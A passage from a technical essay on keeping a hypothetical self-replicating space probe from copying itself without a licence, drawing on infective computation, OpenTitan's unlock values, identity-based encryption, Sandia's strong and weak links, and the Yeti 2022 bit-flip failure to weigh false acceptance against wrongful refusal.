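Skipping the test does not supply the missing key, so an unlicensed probe still has only noise. But it does bring back the danger of mutation, which a wide-block cipher would have reduced without a test.

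### Computations that spoil their own output

Infective computation is meant to make a program's result useless after a fault, without testing for the fault. It began as a protection for devices that sign messages with RSA. To save time, such a device can use CRT-RSA, which calculates a signature separately for each of the device's two secret primes and combines the halves. If a fault disturbs one half, the wrong signature can reveal a prime, so the device must not release it.

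Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *Countermeasures Against High-Order Fault-Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*, compared the two ways of preventing this. A test-based program checks whether two numbers, a and b, are equal and returns an error if they differ. An infective program computes c = a − b + 1, which is 1 only if a and b are equal, and raises the signature to the power c without branching. In the earlier RSA example with n = 33, the signature was 16. If a and b are both 4, then c is 1 and the signature stays 16. If a fault changes a to 5, then c is 2, and the program outputs the wrong signature 25, the remainder when 16² = 256 is divided by 33.

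Rauzy and Guilley proved that the two forms are equivalent. Every such check tests whether two numbers are equal, so a programmer can write it either way, and an attack on one form has a counterpart against the other. They still recommend the infective form, because forcing a large intermediate number to zero is harder in practice than skipping a branch. Using their software, they found that two such zeroing faults defeated a published infective scheme designed to withstand two faults. One fault set half of the signature calculation to zero, and the other set its checksum to zero, so the two values matched. Their remedy is to check each equality n times, which protects against at least n faults.

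A probe could use the same trick to unlock its blueprint:

```
key = STORED_KEY + (v - h)
```

Here `v` is the value recovered from the signature and `h` is the licence's hash. A valid licence makes the difference zero and leaves the right key, while a false one gives a wrong key. This is better than a branch, but the probe still carries `STORED_KEY`. If a fault makes the program read `h` in place of `v`, the difference is zero and the factory starts.

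Infective schemes for AES have a poor record. One appeared in 2012, and an attack on it followed in 2013. Tupsamudre, Bisht and Mukhopadhyay (2014) described another loophole and proposed an improved version in *Destroying Fault Invariant with Randomization*. Battistello and Giraud (2016) then broke the improved version in four ways in *A Note on the Security of CHES 2014 Symmetric Infective Countermeasure*. AES repeats its operations over several rounds, and the scheme had not protected the round counter. These attacks extract a secret key from a device that encrypts, so they would not transfer directly to a verifier, but they show that removing the obvious test can leave another value vulnerable, in this case the round counter.

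### OpenTitan's unlock value

OpenTitan, an open-source security chip design, turns a signature check into a number that the hardware needs. According to OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation*, the chip runs code from its flash memory only if a certain register holds the 32-bit value a26a38f7 (in base 16). Any other value causes an error.

The chip requires two signatures on its software, one using elliptic curves (ECDSA) and one using hashes (SLH-DSA), and each check produces part of the value. The elliptic-curve check, in OpenTitan's *ecdsa_p256_verify.c*, recovers a number from the signature and XORs it with the expected number and eight fixed constants. If the two numbers match, they cancel and leave only the constants, which XOR to 2f06b4e0. XORing this with the result of the hash-based check gives a26a38f7. If any part of the recovered number is wrong, the program replaces the result with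 all 1s.

The chip already holds the secret that seems to be missing. The eight constants are in the program, so anyone can work out 2f06b4e0 from the source code, and OpenTitan's *flash_exec.h* prints the complete unlock value. A fault that made the program use the expected number instead of the recovered one would leave exactly the same constants as a genuine signature. The flash controller also has to check the value it receives against the correct one, and that comparison has a yes-or-no result.

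The design is still much stronger than one that relies on a single bit. The unlock value has 17 ones, so random damage to a register full of zeros would have to flip exactly those 17 bits to produce it. The programmers also avoid keeping the complete value in memory just to test whether the check succeeded.

Another part of OpenTitan comes closer to the missing-secret argument. When the chip starts, it hashes the program in its read-only memory and mixes the hash into the root key from which it derives other keys. It also compares the hash with a stored one, but the documentation calls this an extra safety check and says "the real security" comes from the key. If someone alters the program, the chip may still run, but its root key will be wrong, so it can no longer prove its identity.

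A probe could derive the blueprint's key from a secret in the licence and a hash of the stored verifier and encrypted blueprint. Damage to the verifier or the encrypted blueprint would then produce the wrong key. As with the laser attack on the RP2350, a fault might make the chip hash an undamaged spare instead, but the chip would still lack the licence's secret.

The makers could also remove the comparison of probe numbers by including the probe's own number in the hash used for the signature check. OpenTitan's *Mask ROM Signature Verification Module* does this for software meant for particular devices. It reads details such as the device's identity from the hardware and includes them in the hash, so software signed for another device fails the signature check without a separate test. A flipped bit in `MY_NUMBER` would still make a probe respond to another probe's licence.

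### Signatures that serve as keys

Sending the same key in every licence fails once probes copy themselves. The parent passes on its encrypted blueprint, so the key that decrypts the parent's copy also decrypts the offspring's, and one recorded licence would work for the whole lineage. Each probe therefore needs a blueprint encrypted for its own key, and a parent must be able to encrypt its offspring's copy without being able to decrypt it later.

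Identity-based encryption makes this possible. Anyone with the makers' public key can encrypt a message using a piece of text, such as "probe 6, licence 13, one copy". Only the makers can compute the key that decrypts it, and in the Boneh–Franklin scheme this key is also the makers' signature on the text.

The scheme uses points on an elliptic curve. Adding 28 copies of a point P gives another point, 28P, but with numbers of realistic size, nobody knows a practical way to work out the multiplier from the point. A pairing is a function that turns two points aP and bP into g^(ab), where g is a fixed number. With small multipliers, the steps are:

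1. The makers' private key is 7 and their public key is 7P.
2. The text of the licence hashes to a point Q. Suppose that Q equals 4P, although nobody needs to know the 4.
3. Whoever fits the lock picks a random number, say 5. They pair Q with 7P to get g^28 and raise it to the fifth power, which gives g^140. They encrypt the blueprint's key with this number, store 5P next to it and erase the 5.
4. To issue the licence, the makers sign its text by computing 7Q, which is 28P.
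5. The probe pairs 28P with the stored 5P and gets g^140, which opens the lock.

Nothing in step 5 asks whether the signature is valid. A forged or damaged one gives another number, which decrypts the blueprint's key to noise. An unlicensed probe has only 4P, 5P and 7P, and nobody knows a practical way to get g^140 from those. (A large quantum computer could recover the multipliers, so the makers would prefer a version that uses lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA.)

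Step 3 requires none of the makers' secrets, so a parent can carry it out during a licensed run. The parent copies the encrypted blueprint unchanged, then encrypts the blueprint's key again with the makers' public key, including the offspring's number in the text to be encrypted. If the parent's copy of the public key is damaged, the makers will probably be unable to decrypt the result.

Witness encryption would be more flexible. It locks a message with a mathematical statement, and anyone who has a proof of the statement can open it. The makers could keep SLH-DSA, for example, and let a valid signature serve as the proof. But the basic definition guarantees secrecy only when the statement is false, and the statement "a valid signature exists" is true even before anyone computes the signature. The makers would therefore need a stronger form of witness encryption. General schemes are also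 far too slow for practical use.

### Broadcast instructions and parts the probe cannot make

A more direct method is to keep the whole blueprint at home. In what Freitas and Merkle call a broadcast architecture, replicators carry no blueprint and follow instructions sent from outside. They compare this to the ribosomes in a cell, which build proteins by following instructions in messenger molecules (mRNA) from the nucleus. Blocking the messages stops production. In one experiment they cite, a molecule that blocked a single type of message cut production of the protein it encoded by 98%.

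Sending a blueprint to a distant probe could be very slow. At one bit per second, a rate chosen only for illustration, a one-gigabyte blueprint would take about 254 years to send, while a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes. Encryption lets the makers store the blueprint on board and send only the key. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, a later version of the guidelines, suggests broadcasting encrypted instructions to machines that have none of their own. He accepts that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most built-in controls.

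The makers could also withhold a physical part. In the guidelines of 2000, "vitamins" are artificial substances that a replicator needs but cannot find in nature. A probe's vitamin might be a sealed control chip that its factory cannot make. Freitas and Merkle attribute the safety of both methods to the physical separation between the replicator and something it needs.

One advantage of a vitamin over a key is that each use depletes the supply. Suppose a founder leaves with 20 control chips, each offspring needs one, and parents pass on some of the rest. The lineage can have at most 20 copies, whatever happens to the verifiers, the counters or the blueprint. Once a key has opened the blueprint, however, the permitted number of copies is again an ordinary stored number, which a flipped bit can raise.

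But chips already on board satisfy the first premise and not the second, because a faulty probe could use all 20 without a licence. Sending each chip after launch would fix that, but a probe ten light years away would wait a century for a delivery travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The chip also has to do essential work. If the factory needs it only because a program tests for its presence, skipping the test removes the need.

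### Plaintext left after a licensed copy

During a licensed run, the probe holds both the key and the readable blueprint, so the premise that it does not hold the secret is false until it erases them. If a fault prevents the erasure, the probe can keep copying itself without another licence.

Failing to erase the secret is less of a danger than a fault in an ordinary verifier, because a probe that has never received a licence has no secret to erase. If a flight lasts 10,000 years and building a copy takes one, the secret is on board for about a ten-thousandth of the time. A parent that stayed unlocked could still build unlicensed copies, but if it fitted each copy with a working lock, the copies could not copy themselves. If it passed on the readable blueprint instead, the copies would inherit the fault.

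If the probe kept the decrypted text only in memory that loses its contents without power, switching that memory off would erase the text. The makers could also have the factory decrypt a small section of the blueprint, build the parts it describes and erase it before decrypting the next, so that the whole blueprint would never be readable at once.

This conflicts with the wide-block cipher, which has to process the whole text before any of it can be trusted. A compromise would be to divide a one-gigabyte blueprint into 1,000 sections, each with its own key and its own wide-block encryption. An error would then destroy one megabyte, which should still stop the copying if every section describes something essential. If each erasure failed one time in 1,000, about one section would remain after a run, and an unlicensed copy would need all 1,000. This estimate assumes that the erasures fail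 independently, but a broken erasing circuit could leave every section intact.

A probe can get the secret from another probe instead of from a licence, which is assumed to be the only source. A parent with a readable blueprint could transmit it to its neighbours, for example through a system meant for sharing repairs. The makers could prevent this by keeping the memory that holds readable text disconnected from the radio.

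### A body that can be measured

Encryption hides the probe's blueprint, but the probe's body contains much of the same information. A factory that could measure its own machines and turn the measurements into instructions would not need the blueprint.

A random fault is very unlikely to create that ability, because measuring thousands of parts and working out how to assemble them takes a long, coordinated program. But a repair system might already have much of that ability. If the probe measures a worn gear and makes a new one, the measurements are a readable plan for that gear. Over a long flight, such plans could cover most of the machine.

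The makers could design the repair system so that it cannot make a few essential parts, such as a control chip with details too fine for the probe's instruments. The factory could then replace gears and motors without a licence but could not build a complete offspring. The withheld parts would be "vitamins", which the factory needs but cannot make. The probe would have to carry spares of them for its own repairs, and a fault could divert those spares into copies. Giving up universal construction would also help, because the factory would have fewer ways to replace the withheld parts.

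### A secret lost to radiation

Radiation damage cannot decrypt an encrypted blueprint, but it can prevent a probe with a valid licence from decrypting it. A one-gigabyte blueprint fills 125 million words of error-correcting memory, about 80,000 times as many as the small verifier in the earlier estimate. At the same assumed upset rate, daily scrubbing leaves a 1.2% chance that at least one word becomes uncorrectable during the flight. If the probe scrubs only once a century, the expected number of uncorrectable words is about 430.

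In counter mode, each would damage a small part of the blueprint. With a wide-block cipher, a single one would ruin all of it, so the encryption that best prevents mutation also turns small damage into a wrongful refusal. A second copy of the encrypted blueprint would help a great deal. The probe could repair each damaged word from the other copy before decrypting, and even with scrubbing once a century, the chance that both copies lose the same word is only about 0.15%. (This leaves out the rarer words with three flipped bits.)

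The spare copy has to be encrypted too. An unencrypted one would survive damage better, since a few wrong bits would not destroy the rest, but it would give the factory everything the makers meant to withhold.

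## Interlocks that stay locked, and the cost of wrongful refusal

An interlock disables the factory by withholding something physical, usually power, until a set condition is met, whereas encryption withholds information. Nuclear weapons contain interlocks of this kind, since the weapons must work when their owners authorise it but must not go off in a plane crash or a fire.

### Strong links and weak links

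Engineers based the safety of early nuclear weapons partly on guesses that soldered joints would come apart in an accident, or that a short circuit would turn the weapon into a dud (Donnell, 2011, *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*). In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell from it. The breakup and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and a single low-voltage switch kept it from detonating. Later tests showed that cables, circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in accident conditions and could let stray electricity reach the weapon's charging circuits.

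Donnell works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory that now bases its designs on three principles. Isolation puts a barrier between energy and the parts that could use it to cause a detonation. The weapon must also work, so the barrier needs a way through. Incompatibility means that only energy or information that an accident is unlikely to produce can unlock it. Inoperability means that severe damage predictably disables the weapon.

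A strong link is a rugged barrier that unlocks only when it receives its own signal. In Sandia Lab News (2013), an engineer compares one missile warhead's firing system to a vault. Its two strong links are the doors, one an electrical shutter and the other a magnetic one. A weak link is a part the weapon needs in order to detonate, and it should fail in an accident before the strong links do. In a fire, for example, it might melt at a temperature that the strong links survive. Isolation then lasts until the weapon is irreversibly inoperable, a result Donnell calls "assured safety".

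US requirements limit the chance of a premature detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and to one in a million per accident. Donnell says nobody can confirm such figures by testing finished weapons, because the tests are too expensive and no number of them would cover every possible accident. He also concedes some aspects of a design never reach the perfection that "assured safety" implies. None of the 32 accidents he counts caused even a partial nuclear detonation, but most happened before 1977, when the first bomb with the modern system of strong and weak links entered the stockpile. The accident record is therefore weak evidence that this system works.

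### A signal that accidents are unlikely to imitate

Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, explain how a strong link recognises its signal. The signal is a sequence of 24 events, each of type A or type B, such as a short or long electrical pulse. They compare the process to a maze with no way back. Each correct event moves the mechanism forward one step, and a single wrong event locks it in a safe position. Steel teeth inside the strong link typically hold the pattern.

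If A and B were equally likely, random events would match a given pattern once in about 17 million attempts (2^24). But damaged equipment tends to repeat itself. Take a pattern of 23 As followed by one B. If a fault produces A 23 times out of 24, the chance of a match is

(23/24)^23 × (1/24) ≈ 1.6%,

or about 1 in 64. With 12 of each type, no such bias can raise the chance above 1 in 17 million, provided that the events are independent. Alternating As and Bs would still be a poor choice, because a loose live wire swinging between two contacts might produce exactly that. Spray and Cooper therefore also balance the pairs AA, AB, BA and BB, allow no run longer than four, and reject patterns that repeat.

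With this method, the wiring and computers between the operator and the strong link do not have to behave predictably in an accident. They only have to carry one event at a time and never store the pattern. The operator supplies the pattern from outside, for example on a memory plug.

Spray and Cooper criticise a practice that broke this rule. One strong link needed a signal of 47 events. On some aircraft, the crew could enter it with eight keystrokes, which a program expanded into the full signal. The program therefore contained much of the pattern. By their formula, a fault with the worst possible bias would have a 1 in 4 chance of producing the eight keystrokes.

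### A factory that starts without power

Sandia's scheme might work in a probe as follows. The factory's power line runs through two strong links and carries no power until each link receives its signal pattern. Each licence contains both patterns. After accepting the licence's signature, the verifier passes the patterns to the links, one event at a time. The verifier must not store the patterns, or a fault could make it send them without a licence.

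If a bit flip in `ok` made the ten-line check accept a burst of static, the program would still reach `build_copies`, but the factory would have no power unless the static also contained the right patterns. If each of a billion probes had one 24-event strong link and received one burst of unbiased static, about 60 factories would start. With two strong links that use unrelated patterns, the expected number for the whole fleet falls to about 0.000004.

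The patterns do not replace the signature, since anyone who has seen one licence knows them. Conversely, Spray and Cooper point out that encryption adds nothing to safety in an accident. A probe would need both the signature, to protect against forgers, and the unique signal, to protect against noise.

A mechanical strong link has no stored bits for a particle to flip, but its moving parts might stick over thousands of years. A link that stuck locked would cause a wrongful refusal, while one that stuck unlocked after a licensed run would leave the factory's power on. The probe would also have to erase the unlocking patterns after each run, as it would the key to an encrypted blueprint.

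The weak link would be a part that the factory cannot work without and that radiation or age destroys. It could be a control chip that fails at a lower radiation dose than the verifier, or a chip that runs only on a battery powered by carbon-14, which has a half-life of about 5,700 years. If the chip needs a tenth of the battery's original power, it will stop after about 19,000 years. A probe that arrived after 10,000 years would still have about 30% of that original power. Nobody has tested either idea in a probe.

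### Whether the weak link fails first

The scheme fails if the strong links give way while the weak link still works. Helton, Pilch and Sallaberry (2013), in *Probability of Loss of Assured Safety*, calculate the chance of this in a fire. To check their methods, they use a case in which every link has the same distribution of failure times. With w weak links and s strong links, the chance that all the strong links fail before any weak link is then

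w! × s! / (w + s)!

Here 3!, for example, means 3 × 2 × 1. With one of each, the chance is 1/2. Adding a second strong link reduces it only to 1/3. These are test cases rather than estimates for real weapons, but they show that calling a part "weak" achieves nothing unless it fails earlier.

Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, in *Margins associated with loss of assured safety*, measure the safety margin as the time at which the strong links fail minus the time at which the weak links fail. A probe's designers could do the same for the verifier. Suppose that a flight takes 10,000 years, that the weak link lasts 15,000 years on average, and that wear makes the verifier fail open after 30,000 years on average. If both lifetimes follow a bell curve, the result depends heavily on how much they vary:

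| Standard deviation | Weak link fails before arrival | Verifier fails open before the weak link fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the average life | 0.04% | 0.0004% |
| 20% of the average life | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Doubling the variation in lifetimes makes the verifier about 3,000 times as likely to fail before the weak link. An error in the averages would be worse. If the weak link also lasted 30,000 years on average, the verifier would fail first half the time.

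In a fire, the same heat reaches both links within minutes or hours, and engineers can measure a melting point in advance. Even then, a link may not fail at once. Oberkampf's *Effect of delayed link failure on probability of loss of assured safety* studies how such delays affect the risk. Nobody can measure how a chip ages over 10,000 years, so for most weak links engineers could predict the order of failure but not test it. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories recommend safety features that require the fewest specific assumptions about the environment. By that standard, carbon-14 is a good choice, because its decay hardly depends on temperature or radiation.

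Weak links of this kind would not protect against bit flips. Total dose builds up slowly, but a single particle can flip a bit of `ok` in the first year, when any weak link meant to survive the flight will still be intact. The 31% chance of a false-accepting state on an unscrubbed flight came entirely from such flips. A weak link could remove old, worn-out probes, but the makers would have to rely on the strong links and scrubbing to protect against bit flips.

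### A probe that repairs its weak link

A bomb carries nothing to replace a melted weak link, so the damage is permanent. But a probe's factory makes parts, and its repair system would normally replace a dead control chip. It might instead route signals around the chip, much as NASA's engineers moved Voyager 1's code out of a failed chip.

The makers could leave the weak link off the list of parts to repair, but that list is stored data. A heritable fault that added the weak link to the list would give a lineage more time to copy itself, so selection would favour the fault.

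A weak link that the factory cannot make would be safer, provided that the probe carries no usable spares. Carbon-14 batteries help here because spares decay at the same rate as the one in use. If a parent gave its offspring a battery from the founder's stock, that battery would be as old as the parent's own, so the batteries of the whole lineage would run down together. The repair system could still defeat this limit by connecting old batteries in parallel. After 19,000 years, ten of them would supply as much power as one new battery, enough to run the chip for another 19,000 years.

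The makers could also seal the weak link and the verifier into one unit, so that the probe could not replace either without the other. A repair would then extend the probe's life, but it would also install a new verifier, which would be sound if the blueprint was. Although this approach would not prevent a bypass, it seems more promising than forbidding the repair, because it does not require the repair system to leave a broken part alone for thousands of years.

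### Refusals that last for ever

Sandia's single-try strong link locks permanently after one wrong event. A verifier could likewise lock after ten failed checks, which would stop a forger from trying repeatedly. But radiation might cause the same lockout without any forger. Spray and Cooper address crashes, fires and electrical faults, so the claim about radiation is an inference from how the devices work.

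Suppose the verifier counts failed checks in a 32-bit number and locks when the count reaches ten. If the count is zero, 28 of the 32 possible single-bit flips raise it to 16 or more, and the verifier locks without having received any messages. At the flip rate assumed earlier, and without error correction, this would happen to about 1% of probes in 10,000 years. A four-bit counter would avoid the problem, since a single flip can raise it from zero to at most eight.

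A 2,048-bit RSA public key and its exponent are a bigger target, with about a 53% chance of at least one flip over the same flight. Nearly every probe with such a flip would refuse its first genuine licence. The makers might then resend the licence, which would lock the probe after ten attempts. Error correction and spare copies of the key would make such failures much rarer.

The strong link could also lock by accident. If a faulty computer sent it random events, each would have at best an even chance of being right, so after ten events only about one link in 1,000 would not have locked. A particle strike on the wire should be harmless, because the pulse would probably be far too short for the mechanism to register as an event.

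In 2021, one flipped bit permanently disabled Yeti 2022, a Certificate Transparency log that millions of websites relied on indirectly. Certificate Transparency logs are public records of the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Each log hashes its entries, combines the hashes into a single root hash, and signs the root, which commits the log to those contents. On 30 June, monitoring programs found that Yeti 2022's signed root did not match its entries.

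In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer (2021) traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert, which ran the log, reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the log signed the root. Ayer calculated the correct hash, flipped each of its bits in turn, and found that one altered version matched the log. He suspected a hardware error, perhaps from a cosmic ray. O'Brien (2021), writing for Google's browser team in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

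DigiCert could not repair the log. It would have had to find a certificate whose hash matched the damaged hash, which no known method can do, or sign a second root that contradicted the first. Andrew Ayer, in his message to the mailing list, contrasts this with an earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018, where the signed root was still usable and the operator could correct the entries the log returned. In a probe, a bit flip that damaged the blueprint's hash just before the makers signed it would have a similar effect, because every verifier would refuse the undamaged blueprint. The makers could catch the error by checking the signature before launch, but not if it happened in a later update that left the old version unusable.

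Chrome retired the certificate log Yeti 2022 on 21 July, and web users noticed nothing. Seven logs had already failed without affecting them. Yeti's failure was permanent, but browsers required each certificate to carry receipts from two to five logs, depending on how long it was valid, so that losing one log would not invalidate the certificate.

### Weighing the two errors

A designer can compare a strict verifier with a lenient one by choosing the design that minimises

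(chance of false acceptance × its cost) + (chance of wrongful refusal × its cost).

Suppose the makers have two designs. The strict one has a weak link and a permanent lockout. Its chance of a false acceptance is one in a million per probe, but 90% of the probes wrongly refuse. The lenient one lets the makers reverse a lockout, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false acceptance and a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal. (All these figures are invented for illustration.)

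In the first case, the makers send 1,000 cheap probes to a region where 100 would be enough. Let the loss of one probe cost 1 unit and a false acceptance cost a million. In the second case, they send one probe that they cannot replace, and its loss costs 100,000 units. The expected costs per probe are:

| | Strict design | Lenient design |
|---|---|---|
| **One of 1,000 cheap probes** | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 |
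| **A single irreplaceable probe** | 1 + 90,000 = 90,001 | 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 |

The strict design causes about 50 times less loss than the lenient one for the fleet, but about 80 times more for the single probe, although a false acceptance causes the same loss in both cases. The strict design is better whenever a false acceptance causes more than about 9,000 times as much loss as a wrongful refusal.

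The rule treats every lost probe as equally costly, which is only roughly true. Losing 900 out of 1,000 might not matter, while losing the last one would end the mission. If each probe independently has a 90% chance of refusing, there is almost no chance that all 1,000 refuse, but a 35% chance that all of them refuse in a fleet of ten. A design flaw that made every probe refuse could disable a fleet of any size, so the number of spares is a poor guide to the mission's risk unless they fail for different reasons.

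The harm from a false acceptance is much harder to estimate. The makers can estimate it for a lineage that stays below the runaway threshold, but not easily for one above it. For anyone who regards a runaway lineage as unboundedly bad, the rule rejects every design with a working factory, which is close to Sagan and Newman's position. Someone who shares Ellery's doubts about runaway copying will accept a more lenient design. The choice of design therefore depends heavily on a disagreement that the arithmetic cannot settle.

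### Refusals that the makers can reverse

Makers could fix the causes of many refusals, such as a damaged key with a good spare copy, so a permanent lockout would waste sound probes. Sandia faced a similar choice. Some aircraft needed a way to return a weapon to its safe state after the crew had sent the signal, so Sandia used a strong link that could be reset and tried again. Spray and Cooper say that the safety of such a link "can only be delay, not prevention", because a fault that keeps producing signals will eventually produce the right one. They allowed for a fault that operated the switch as fast as possible for 30 days, and the designers lengthened the pattern from 24 events to 47.

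A probe's strong link would have to withstand repeated attempts for much longer. To keep the chance of an accidental match below one in a million, a single-try device needs 20 unbiased events. A device that faces one attempt a day for 10,000 years needs 42, and one that faces an attempt every second over the same period needs 59. Spray and Cooper allow a further factor of 100 to 1,000 for hidden weaknesses in the pattern, which would take seven to ten more events. A longer signal is therefore enough to protect a recoverable strong link against random noise.

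The greater danger is the reset command, which gives a forger something new to attack. The command needs its own signature check, preferably with a separate key, since a damaged licence key might otherwise block the reset too. A reset should clear the failure count and reload the verifier from a clean copy, but it should never switch on the factory. A forger who faked a reset would still need to get a false licence accepted.

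A false reset would still give the forger ten more attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, a forger who gets a hundred such rounds would succeed 63% of the time. The makers could limit resets physically, for example by having each one burn out a fuse. With three fuses, the forger gets at most 40 attempts and a 4% chance. But the forger could also use up the fuses on purpose and leave the probe permanently locked.

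A timed lock would need no command to release it. If the verifier locked for a year after ten failures, a forger could make about 270 attempts in 27 years, instead of the roughly 10,000 possible at one message a day. Counting only these attempts, the number of unlicensed copies would stay below the runaway threshold if each false licence had less than a 0.37% chance of acceptance. The forger could still send ten false licences each time the lock expired, so the verifier would check a genuine licence only if it arrived before the tenth false one.
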